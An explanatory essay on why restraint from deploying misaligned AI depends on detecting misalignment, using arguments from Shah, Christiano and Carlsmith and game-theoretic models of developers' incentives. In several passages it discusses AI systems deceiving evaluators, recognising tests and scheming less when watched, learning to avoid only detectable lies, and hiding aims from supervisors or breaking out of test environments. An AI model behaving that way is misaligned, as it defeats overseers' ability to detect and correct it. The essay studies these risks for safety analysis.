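# Why restraint from building unaligned AI depends on being able to detect misalignment

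## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend. A misaligned (or unaligned) system pursues other aims, in ways that could do serious harm. Restraint here means deciding not to train, use internally or release a system that one could build. Restraint from building misaligned AI seems to require a way of finding out which systems are misaligned. Without one, a developer may sincerely want to avoid misaligned AI and still build it. This is a problem for a common reply to some researchers' fear that a very capable misaligned system could escape human control. The reply is that the people who build AI would be among the victims, so they have every reason not to build such a system. They would fix or shelve any system they found to be misaligned, and if the problem turned out to be general, they could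 agree with one another to hold back.

### The optimistic case

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave one of the clearest versions of the reply in an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In the transcript, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. He had not adjusted the estimate for other researchers' opinions, and it covered only the risk from systems that optimise for goals other than ours. It was a rough guess about systems that did not yet exist, so his reasoning matters more than the number.

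Rohin Shah's argument relied mostly on gradual progress. He expected AI to improve in steps, so that systems would fail in survivable ways before they failed in fatal ones, and he expected researchers to correct the underlying fault instead of patching the symptom. He thought institutions would take this care because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He contrasted this with nuclear deterrence, where a state gains from being able to hurt the other side, since nobody gains in that way from an AI that also destroys its makers. He guessed, with very little confidence, that the chance of doom would be about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. About five months later, he summarized the interview in his Alignment Newsletter, writing that we will see the problems in advance and solve them because "nobody wants to build unaligned AI".

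That summary combines a claim about what developers can detect with a claim about what they want, and the interviewers had pressed Shah on detection. Asya Bergal asked about failures that nobody recognises, after which developers train a bigger version that has learned to deceive them. Shah answered that it would be strange for people not to notice a system deliberately hiding information, and that somebody would investigate, though he granted that he had no particular argument why it couldn't happen. Nearly every path to extinction he could imagine involved deception, and he would be very surprised if no less harmful case of deception had come to light first. His optimism therefore included a forecast that early deceptive systems will be clumsy enough to catch.

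A week later, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, more explicitly linked people's reluctance to build unaligned AI to their ability to recognize misalignment. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that a big part of why one doesn't expect people to build unaligned AI is that "they don't want to", and that more people can act when the case for concern is clearer and stronger. A suspicion that trial and error might fail is a much weaker case than an argument that it must. Christiano also wanted evidence that would persuade a reasonably broad group, beyond those already worried. Legible evidence is evidence that the people who must act on it can understand and find convincing. Shah similarly wrote in his newsletter that he would worry more if the risk were real but not everyone agreed that it was by the time powerful systems arrived.

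In the discussion under that newsletter, one commenter feared that machine-learning researchers would sweep safety problems under the rug. Someone replied with a thought experiment in which there is extremely compelling evidence that any AI system run with more than a certain amount of computing power would kill everyone. People probably would not ignore or hide that evidence. But the thought experiment assumes that everyone knows which systems are deadly without having to examine them, because developers can measure computing power. Telling them apart is harder when deadly and harmless systems run on the same hardware, come out of the same training methods and give the same pleasant answers.

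### The argument in premises

The claim that restraint depends on detection can be set out like this:

1. Developers want to avoid misaligned systems. They do not want to avoid AI as such, because they expect large benefits from systems that work as intended.
2. The rule that fits this wish is selective: hold back the misaligned systems and go ahead with the rest.
3. Developers can follow a selective rule only if they can tell, at the time of the decision, which systems are misaligned.
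4. If they cannot tell, the rule gives no guidance about any particular system.
5. So without detection, the wish to avoid misaligned AI does not by itself lead anyone to hold back a misaligned system.

Some of the premises are weaker than others. Someone could reject the second by proposing a less selective rule that stops every system above some limit. The third treats the ability to tell aligned systems from misaligned ones as all or nothing, but evidence comes in degrees. A developer who sees a 30% chance that its new model is misaligned may well hold it back without having detected misalignment. Game theory can address how such uncertainty changes incentives among rivals.

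These objections leave a narrower claim intact. A developer that cannot detect misalignment can still hold systems back, but it cannot hold back only the dangerous ones. Without evidence about individual systems, it has to treat them all alike, so it will release all of them or none, depending on how likely it thinks misalignment is in general and how much it stands to gain.

### Systems that look good enough to release

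The same difficulty appears in a well-known argument for taking the risk seriously, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith used six premises to argue for the risk that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2070. He put the chance at about 5%, then raised it a year later to more than 10%. His third premise is that it would be much harder to build capable, planning systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they receive in use than to build ones that would, but that are still at least "superficially attractive to deploy".

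Carlsmith starts from a position close to Shah's. He points out that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying, so we would not see constant crashes. Similarly, a house-cleaning robot that kills the cat will not sell. Ordinary self-interest therefore keeps blatantly misaligned systems off the market. But it filters out only systems whose faults somebody can see, so the ones that remain are a mixture of aligned systems and systems with undetected faults. In Carlsmith's account, a decision to deploy depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment, and on the costs and benefits they attach to being right or wrong. "Nobody wants to build unaligned AI" is a statement about the costs and benefits. People who want to avoid building unaligned AI can still be mistaken about whether a system is aligned.

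Faults may stay hidden because tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet, or because a system with aims of its own does better by passing the test. The second problem does not arise with aircraft. Carlsmith describes a rudimentary case of it from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms had no understanding of the test, but selection led them to stop replicating whenever they were in the test environment. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to perform certain tasks only some of the time, which let some of them through.

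Test awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is evaluating it, which may change how it behaves. In its introduction to a podcast interview with Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, 80,000 Hours reported that models increasingly recognise tests and tend to scheme less when they do. Hobbhahn defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals.

Carlsmith disagrees with Shah about how much early, survivable failures will help. He calls them warning shots and thinks people rely on them too much. Developers may notice a problem without solving it. For example, penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that would be detected. More capable systems are also better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warning shots could become rarer even if nothing has improved. Some developers may also see the danger and continue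 anyway, for profit or to keep up with a competitor, just as people have knowingly risked death for power, military victory and scientific discovery. In that case, even conclusive evidence of misalignment wouldn't lead to restraint. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still growing decades later. Detection may therefore be necessary for selective restraint, but it isn't sufficient.

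### Alignment, tests and deployment

"Alignment" has broader and narrower meanings. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the common one, that a system behaves in accordance with human intentions or values. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained a narrower notion, intent alignment, which means that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. Under this notion, honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. Carlsmith gives the example of a trading system that is trying to make money for its owner but buys a stock that falls. Its behaviour is unintended, but the fault lies in its competence. He contrasts an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. This distinction complicates detecting misalignment, because observers who see the harm still have to infer the aim behind it.

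Carlsmith also distinguishes full alignment from practical alignment. No physically possible input would make a fully aligned system misbehave because of a problem with its objectives. A practically aligned system meets this standard on the inputs it will actually receive. Practical alignment is what ultimately matters, and it depends partly on who will use the system, for what, and with what opportunities to do harm. Assessing it therefore requires predicting how people will use the system as well as examining the system itself.

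*Giving AIs safe motivations* divides the tools for detecting misalignment into those that study a system's behaviour and those that study its internal cognition. In an evaluation, which studies behaviour, testers give a system prepared tasks and watch what it does. The most serious limitation of evaluations is that testers cannot safely give a system a real chance to seize power to see whether it would. Interpretability studies internal cognition by trying to read the computation inside a model. In 2019, Shah hoped this would become easier as systems learned concepts more like ours, and imagined finding a neuron that responds when one person in a dialogue is deceiving another. An audit is a wider investigation of one system that ends in a judgement about whether something is wrong. It may use both kinds of tools as well as training records.

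Tests and audits can miss misaligned systems or wrongly flag aligned ones. The detection rate is the share of misaligned systems that a test flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of aligned systems that it flags. To measure either rate, researchers need models whose true state they know, so they sometimes train a hidden flaw into a model on purpose, which is called planted misalignment, and score auditors on finding it.

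Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system moves from the laboratory into a position of real-world influence. Deployment can be public, meaning release to customers or the world at large, or internal, meaning the developer's own use of the system, for instance to write code or run experiments. Carlsmith acknowledges that the boundary is often gradual, and that a capable system might deploy itself by breaking out of its test environment. A check made just before public release is too late to prevent anything that went wrong earlier.

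Restraint can be conditional, holding back only the systems that developers or auditors find to be misaligned, or unconditional, holding back every system above some limit, whatever anyone knows about its alignment. Everyday discussion does not separate the two. For example, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts both a general slowdown in progress and a shift of effort between kinds of work as slowing down dangerous AI. The argument that restraint depends on detecting misalignment is about conditional restraint. It applies much less to a proposal such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is motivated mainly by misalignment but relies on locating AI chips.

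### Whose flaw, and who has to see it

"Detection" can mean finding a flaw in one's own system, a flaw in a rival's system, or a breach of an agreement, and the evidence available for each is quite different.

A developer looking for a flaw in its own system has the best access anyone could have. It holds the model's weights (the numbers set during training), knows the training data, and can run the system as often as it likes. The obstacles are the limits of current science and possibly the system's own behaviour under test.

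A flaw in a rival's system is harder to find, because outsiders usually have only the public product and whatever the rival chooses to publish. Suppose firm A discovers that its model is misaligned and shelves it, while firm B has trained a similar model and found no problem. A's discovery will restrain B only if A can demonstrate it to B, and B may suspect that A wants a competitor to slow down. A joint halt may also require common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the fact, knows that the others know it, and so on.

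*Against racing to AGI* (2025) proposes enforceable international agreements on what safe development of artificial general intelligence requires, and treats verification as a central means of building confidence that the parties comply. The difficulty of verification depends on what the agreement prohibits. If A and B promise not to train any model above a certain size, an inspector can look for chips and electricity use without judging whether any model is aligned. If they promise not to deploy misaligned models, the inspector must show that a system is misaligned to establish a breach, and so faces all the difficulties of detecting misalignment. An agreement on procedure, such as a promise to run certain tests before release, falls in between. An inspector can check that the firm ran the tests, but whether the tests would find anything remains an open question.

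### Detecting misalignment and verifying alignment

Detecting misalignment means obtaining evidence that a given system is misaligned, while verifying alignment means obtaining evidence strong enough to conclude that it is not. The two require very different evidence. One clear record of a model sabotaging its overseers may be enough to detect misalignment, but a long run of records without misbehavior does not by itself verify alignment, because a model with a well-hidden flaw would produce the same records.

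Whether a developer needs detection or verification depends on the rule's default, meaning what happens when there is no evidence either way. Under "deploy unless flagged", the developer releases a system if nobody has found anything wrong with it, and so needs detection. Shops sell kitchen chairs on roughly this basis. Under "hold unless cleared", which is roughly how regulators treat new medicines, the developer holds the system back until somebody has shown that it is safe, and so needs verification.

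The fourth premise of the dependence argument (no detection, no guidance) is strictly true only of a rule that has no default. If there are ten new systems and no working test, a deploy-unless-flagged rule releases all ten, including the misaligned ones, while a hold-unless-cleared rule releases none. The cautious default therefore yields restraint without detection, but only by making conditional restraint unconditional. Under the first premise, developers don't want to give up AI as such, so we should expect them to loosen the definition of "cleared" instead.

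The definition of clearance can't require complete assurance of alignment, because then no system would ever pass. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging when military AI is ready for use, calls such assurance "arguably impossible", especially for a system in an open-ended environment. Its framework favours caution because the consequences could be catastrophic. A workable hold-unless-cleared rule therefore needs a lower standard, and somebody has to decide how much remaining risk to accept and on whose behalf.

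### Where the argument sits among the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might survive AI into four stories. In *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. In *alignment*, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. In *oversight*, systems with destructive goals exist, but people reliably detect and disable them.

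Oversight involves detection by definition, and Cappelen and colleagues think it is the wrong thing to rely on for long. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a shutdown switch or a lie detector for AI, and small risks add up over the thousands of years they have in mind. (With an independent one-in-a-thousand risk each year, the chance of getting through a thousand years is about 37%.) Shah's hope draws on several of the stories. Developers have to find a fault before they can either repair it, which helps with alignment, or shelve the system, which resembles a selective version of the cultural plateau.

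That shared need affects the calculated chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as successive layers of protection and multiply the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%; if every layer has only a 10% chance, it is about 66%. But if alignment failed because nobody could tell good systems from bad ones, then oversight, which relies on the same ability, has much less than a 50% chance of holding. Lowering that one figure to 20% raises the total from 6.25% to 10%. Christiano made a related point about what he called saving throws, the several chances for things to turn out well. He argued that a civilisation incompetent enough to fail at the technical problem is also more likely to fail at coordinating.

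Unlike the others, the cultural plateau does not require anyone to sort systems into aligned and misaligned, because it bans all research above some level of capability. The ban does require decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to such a ban, provided it is large enough, an AI system clearly caused it, and people don't think a tweak to the system would have prevented it.

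Because of that last condition, selective restraint somewhat conflicts with a general ban. If auditors can identify one faulty model, the natural response is to withdraw it and carry on with the others. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody tries to halt further development, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

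## What game theory predicts when developers are unsure

A developer deciding whether to release a system usually has only an estimate of how likely it is to be misaligned, and its rivals face the same decision. Game theory studies situations like this, in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A small model with two developers can show how the estimate changes the incentive to hold back. Its numbers are invented, so the pattern matters more than the exact thresholds.

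### Two developers who share a flaw

Suppose A and B have built similar systems by similar methods. Both systems are misaligned with probability p and aligned otherwise. Each developer decides whether to deploy or hold back without seeing the other's decision. If the systems are aligned, a developer that deploys alone gains 1, and two that deploy together split the market and gain 0.5 each. If the systems are misaligned and at least one developer deploys, everyone loses 10, including a developer that held back. A second deployment adds no harm. In all other cases, a developer that holds back gets 0.

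A's expected payoffs are then:

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −10p |
| A deploys | 1 − 11p | 0.5 − 10.5p |

For example, if A deploys alone, it has a (1 − p) chance of gaining 1 and a p chance of losing 10, so its expected payoff is 1 − 11p.

If B holds back, A gains by deploying when 1 − 11p is positive, which means p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. If B deploys, A gets 0.5 − 10.5p by deploying too and −10p by holding back. Deploying is better by 0.5(1 − p), which is positive for every p below 1, even when disaster is nearly certain. B has already exposed everyone to the risk of disaster, so A loses nothing more by deploying and gets half the market if the systems turn out to be aligned. Both developers do better by deploying together than by holding back together only when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

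Below 1/21, then, both developers deploy and both are content with that. (Outsiders, who face the same loss of 10 and may get none of the gain, could reasonably object.)

When p is between 1/21 and 1/11, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by deploying, regardless of what the other does, yet both would be better off if neither deployed. At p = 8%, each loses 0.34 on average if both deploy. An unenforced promise to hold back would not help, because either developer could gain 0.12 by breaking it while the other kept it. A penalty slightly larger than 0.12 would remove that incentive.

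When p is above 1/11, the situation becomes an assurance game, in which each developer does best by making the same choice as the other. Both holding back and both deploying are equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Which one they reach depends on how much each trusts the other to hold back. If A assigns probability q to B holding back, A should hold back when q(11p − 1) is greater than (1 − q) × 0.5(1 − p).

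| p | Each developer's payoff if both deploy | Confidence in B that A needs before holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +0.19 | no level is enough |
| 8% | −0.34 | no level is enough |
| 10% | −0.55 | 82% |
| 12% | −0.76 | 58% |
| 20% | −1.60 | 25% |
| 50% | −4.75 | 5% |

At p = 1, neither developer gains by deploying. A developer that deploys gets −10. This is worse than the 0 it would get by holding back if the other also holds back, and no better than holding back if the other deploys.

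Detection therefore changes which game the developers are playing. Suppose p is again 8%, but both developers see the result of a perfect test. In 92 cases out of 100, the test shows that the systems are safe, so both deploy and each gains 0.5. In the other 8, both know that deployment would be a disaster, so neither has a reason to deploy. The average payoff rises from −0.34 to 0.46 without a treaty, a penalty or any change in what the developers want. A real test moves p only part of the way towards 0 or 1, but that may be enough to change the game. Evidence that raises p from 8% to 20% turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game that needs only a little trust. Raising p to just 10% also produces an assurance game, but each developer then has to be more than 80% sure that the other will hold back.

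### Does a shared disaster rule out a race?

Shah contrasted AI with nuclear deterrence in reply to worries of this kind. When AI Impacts asked whether competition would push people to build more powerful AI despite safety failures, he said this seemed "somewhat untrue", since the developer would be among the victims. He imagined the United States and China each believing that the first to reach advanced AI would win everything. That would worry him a bit, but he expected much less risky behaviour than in an ordinary arms race because extinction would still be worse than losing. He also doubted that there would be a finishing line, because he expected the balance of power to shift continuously as capabilities improved.

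Shah later argued that racing requires a technology that destroys the rival and leaves its user unharmed. The first country with nuclear weapons had such a technology, but misaligned AI would harm its developer too. One reader objected that each side in a nuclear standoff also holds back because it would be destroyed itself. Shah replied that nobody would build AI if all it did was endanger the world.

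In the two-developer model, as in that thought experiment, developers have no reason to race if the gains are zero, because deploying only adds risk. The model contains no outcome in which a deployer escapes a disaster that hits its rival, yet a race still occurs when p is between 1/21 and 1/11. The developers race for the benefits of an aligned system and accept some chance that the system is misaligned. A race therefore needs only potential gains and some doubt about the danger, so Shah's condition is sufficient for a race but not necessary.

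His point about the size of the loss is stronger. If the loss from a disaster is D instead of 10, the two thresholds become 1/(2D + 1) and 1/(D + 1). With D = 1,000, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when p is between about 0.05% and 0.1%. At p = 1%, each developer would need only about 5% confidence that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Developers who regard extinction as a thousand times worse than losing a market should therefore find restraint fairly easy, provided they agree that p is as high as 1%. However, raising D never removes the equilibrium in which both deploy, because A gains nothing by abstaining if it is sure that B will deploy.

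### Private certainty and common knowledge

When p is above 1/11, A's decision depends on what A expects B to do, which depends on what B has seen and what B thinks A has seen. Suppose A's auditors find evidence that puts p at 12%. A should hold back only if it is at least 58% confident that B will too. B will deploy if it has not seen the evidence, so A sends B the auditors' report. A is then unsure whether B has read it, and even after reading it, B is unsure whether A knows.

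Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that even a long chain of such confirmations can fail. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. In the unusual game, both gain if they switch together from their ordinary action to another, but a player who switches alone loses. If the informed player learns it is the unusual game, her computer automatically e-mails the other player's, which sends back a confirmation, and each confirmation is confirmed in turn. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. The players see only how many messages their own computers have sent.

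In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the informed player is Lizzi, the other is Joanna, and the ordinary game has a probability of 0.51. If Joanna receives nothing, the ordinary game is far more likely than a lost message, so she takes the ordinary action. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message or Joanna's reply was lost. Her message is slightly more likely to have been lost, since Joanna could reply only if it arrived. It is therefore more likely than not that Joanna knows nothing and will take the ordinary action, so Lizzi does the same. The same reasoning applies to Joanna after one message, to Lizzi after two, and so on. They never switch from the ordinary action, even after a hundred messages, when each knows that the other knows which game they are playing.

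For the two developers, the ordinary action is deployment and the unusual news is the evidence that p is 12%. At every step, each developer is slightly less than 50% confident that the other will hold back. Each needs to be 58% confident to hold back too, so they both deploy. If the evidence had shown that p was 20%, they would need only 25% confidence, and both could still hold back after a few lost messages. In this model, Rubinstein's problem matters much less when the evidence is very bad than when it is moderately bad.

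*Faulty Communication* found that the conclusion holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold when players choose whether to communicate. The original set-up may seem contrived, since corporate lawyers do not exchange automatic e-mails until one goes missing. Experiments with human players can test whether people reason through as many steps as the argument requires.

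Global games lead to a similar result without any messages. In a global game, the players do not know the true payoffs, and each receives a slightly noisy private signal of them. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through a now-standard example from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993). Two players decide whether to invest. Staying out earns 0. Investing earns θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. If both knew that θ was 0.3, they could settle on either both investing or both staying out. With private signals, each invests only if its signal is above 1/2, however small the noise.

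A player whose signal is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. A player whose signal is slightly above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's signal is lower, and so finds investing too risky. Players with slightly higher signals then stay out for the same reason, and the reasoning repeats for signals up to 1/2. Similarly, a player whose signal is above 1 always invests, and the same steps lead players with signals down to 1/2 to invest. Each player therefore takes the risk-dominant action, which is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to invest or stay out.

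In the two-developer model, holding back becomes risk-dominant when p is above 3/23, or about 13%. Suppose each developer estimates p separately, with a small error. A developer whose estimate is below 1/11, or about 9%, deploys whatever its rival does. One whose estimate is just above 1/11 would hold back only if it were nearly certain that its rival would too. It sees only about even odds of that, so it also deploys. The same reasoning then applies to developers with slightly higher estimates, and so on up to 13%. Between 9% and 13%, developers can therefore both hold back if they share a common estimate, but not if their private estimates differ slightly.

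Only half of the theory applies above 13%. Restraint can spread downwards in the same way only if, at some level of evidence, a developer would hold back whatever its rival did. In this model no level below certainty is enough, so two suspicious developers could both deploy at p = 40%. A modest penalty would create such a level. If whoever deploys a misaligned system loses an extra 0.5, holding back becomes the better choice above p = 50% regardless of the rival, and with small errors the switch to restraint then comes at 12%. This works only for disasters that leave someone able to impose the penalty.

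Publicity can help for a different reason. Morris and Shin show that a public announcement influences behaviour more than its content alone would justify, because it also tells each listener what the others have heard. They describe political scientist Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising, where the price per viewer is unusually high. Chwe found that the advertisers who paid this premium sold products people like to buy when others do, such as beer, rather than products like batteries. By the same logic, an audit result should restrain developers more if they all learn it from a public announcement than if each discovers it separately.

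Publicity can also work against restraint. If a public report is reassuring, a developer with private doubts will expect its rivals to be less worried than it is, and so to deploy. Even good public information doesn't guarantee that developers will coordinate on holding back. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) acknowledges the criticism that public signals such as market prices can restore multiple equilibria. If everyone learned together that p was 12%, the developers could agree to hold back, but they could also all deploy because each expected the others to.

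### Several developers testing one design

With more developers, a single mistaken test may be enough to get a misaligned system released. Suppose five developers independently test the same misaligned design, and each test has a 70% chance of catching the problem. The chance that all five catch it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one test misses it is 83%. To bring that below 5%, each test would need to catch the problem about 99% of the time.

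A pass may well convince a developer to deploy. If the developer began with p = 20% and its test wrongly flags 10% of aligned systems, a pass lowers its estimate to about 8%. That is below 1/11, so the developer deploys even if it expects the other four to hold back.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem that arises when several agents can each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether the action happens therefore depends on the most optimistic agent, and the more agents there are, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the true value. In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With four agents,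 the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, even though all the agents in the model want the common good and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high.

One of their historical cases is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. Others had probably noticed the same thing and kept quiet. When war broke out, Rotblat judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

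Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their data and reasoning. If they cannot communicate, each can judge the action's value by assuming its own estimate is the highest, just as a careful bidder lowers a bid because winning an auction suggests that the bidder overestimated the prize. In one example, the estimated value an agent needs before acting rises from 0 for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

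Sharing results would make a large difference to the five developers. A developer whose test came back clean, but who learned that the other four had flagged the design, should raise its estimate that the design is misaligned from 8% to more than 99%. The developers could also agree to release a design only if most of the tests clear it. That rule would let through about 16% of misaligned designs instead of 83%, and would block fewer than 1% of aligned ones. These figures assume that the tests fail independently. If all five developers use the same test and it fails for the same reason each time, the chance that at least one of them sees a misaligned design pass falls to 30%, but they learn nothing by comparing results.

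*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disagrees, and objects that people invoke the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues recognise the opposite error, in which any one party can block something worthwhile, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. If a single flag were enough to stop a design, five independent tests, each with a 10% false alarm rate, would block 41% of aligned designs. Whether deference to the group does more good than harm depends on how often the proposed action is harmful and how harmful it is, so deference looks much better for a release that might kill everyone than for something minor like a surprise party.

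### When silence gives bad news away

Sharing results would remove much of the danger, and a well-known argument in economics suggests that developers might do it voluntarily. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the reasoning, which it traces to the economist Paul Milgrom. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that any silent firm does not have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news has a reason to disclose too, and so on.

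Suppose four developers have audits that put the risk from their systems at 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and that customers know the four figures but not which developer each belongs to. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each system carries the average risk, 9.5%. The developer with 2% publishes to show that its system is safer than that, and the average for the remaining three rises to 12%. The developer with 6% publishes next, then the one with 10%. The last developer can stay silent, but customers now know that its figure is 20%.

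Sanford Grossman and Milgrom reached this result independently in 1981. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), it requires that the firm always has the information, that the market knows it does, and that disclosure is free. The information must also be verifiable. In Georgiadis's *Module 13*, a seller may report that its quality is at least a certain level or say nothing, but cannot make a plainly false claim. A developer that publishes a clean alignment audit meets the verifiability requirement only if outsiders can check the audit and trust the test behind it.

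The result is weaker when disclosure is expensive. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* covers a model by Robert Verrecchia in which firms with middling news keep quiet because publishing it is not worth the cost. This makes them hard to tell apart from firms that are hiding bad news. For an AI developer, the drawback of disclosure might be that it reveals how the model works. The blog post's title points to another exception, which is when a firm does not know its audience's preferences. Evidence that a model can evade its monitors would alarm a regulator, but it might impress an investor who cares about capability.

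The most important exception here is Ronald Dye's 1985 model, which Smith also covers. In it, the firm may have no information at all. Suppose half of all developers run a perfect test, 20% of designs are flawed, and developers publish clean results and hide bad ones. Out of 100 developers, 40 publish a clean result and 60 stay silent. Of the silent ones, 50 never tested (10 of them have flawed designs without knowing it) and 10 are hiding a flaw. An outsider who hears nothing from a developer should therefore put the chance of a flaw at one in three. If everyone were known to test, silence would prove a flaw. If only a tenth of developers tested, the chance would be about 22%, barely above the 20% base rate, so a developer could hide a bad result without raising much suspicion.

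So a developer may prefer not to look, since it can then truthfully say that it has found nothing. In the two-developer model, it may also have another reason not to test. Suppose A is sure that B will deploy whatever happens. If A tests its system and finds no flaw, it deploys, as it would have done anyway. If it finds a flaw, it suffers the loss of 10 whether it deploys or not. The test cannot improve A's position, so any cost of testing, or any legal trouble from having a bad result on file, is a reason to skip it. The test becomes valuable if its result can also stop B. At p = 20%, two developers who would otherwise hold back could each expect to gain 0.4 from a perfect test that both trusted. Unlike a duty to publish, a duty to test therefore produces the information and gives others reason to be suspicious when a developer reports nothing.

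### When information about rivals raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a case in which more information can do harm. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals the safety level it chose. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The losers get 1 − e from a rival's success, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

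Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give disaster risks of 0%, 33% and 42% respectively. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little reason to cut corners, since it may already be well ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones cut corners, but this can lead to disaster only if a weak team wins, which requires its rival to be weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, two closely matched teams both cut corners, even if both are strong.

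The ranking depends on the settings. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50% when developers know no one's capability, 67% when they know everyone's, and 78% when they know only their own. In the model, the risk always falls when enmity is lower or when capability matters more relative to corner-cutting.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a race in which a higher score makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which any lead is enough to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because a country that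 can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks. In their model, complete ignorance of capabilities is always at least as safe as private knowledge, but real developers don't stay completely ignorant for long.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check and feared that it was far behind, so it rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the rivals were close, and the United States sped up a satellite programme it had been content to leave slow. These examples fit the theory but do not test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

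They also consider a version in which the loser's choices affect the risk, as when both sides carry out dangerous tests during the race. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. AI development seems closer to this version, since a misaligned system could do harm even if its maker came second. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a somewhat more hopeful result for countries that are behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

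None of these results implies that developers would be safer not knowing whether their systems are misaligned. The information in the race models is about how capable rivals are, whereas in the two-developer model it is about whether the systems are dangerous, and a perfect public test makes both developers better off. But a single audit may reveal both kinds of information. A report that a rival's model hid its aims from its supervisors also reveals that the rival has a model capable of doing so. Auditors could publish their alignment findings and keep capability details confidential, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements depend on.

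### Which conclusions depend on the payoffs

The thresholds of 1/21 and 1/11 come from the invented numbers. The prisoner's dilemma exists only because a developer earns more by deploying alone than by deploying alongside the other. If two aligned systems could each earn the full 1, both thresholds would be 1/11, and there would be no range in which deploying was each developer's best choice whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if neither deployed.

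Losing the race may also be worse than the model assumes. Suppose a developer that holds back loses 1, perhaps by going out of business, when its rival successfully deploys an aligned system. The thresholds stay the same, but at p = 20% each developer must now be 50% confident, rather than 25%, that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Shah expects power to shift gradually, which implies that coming second would not be so bad.

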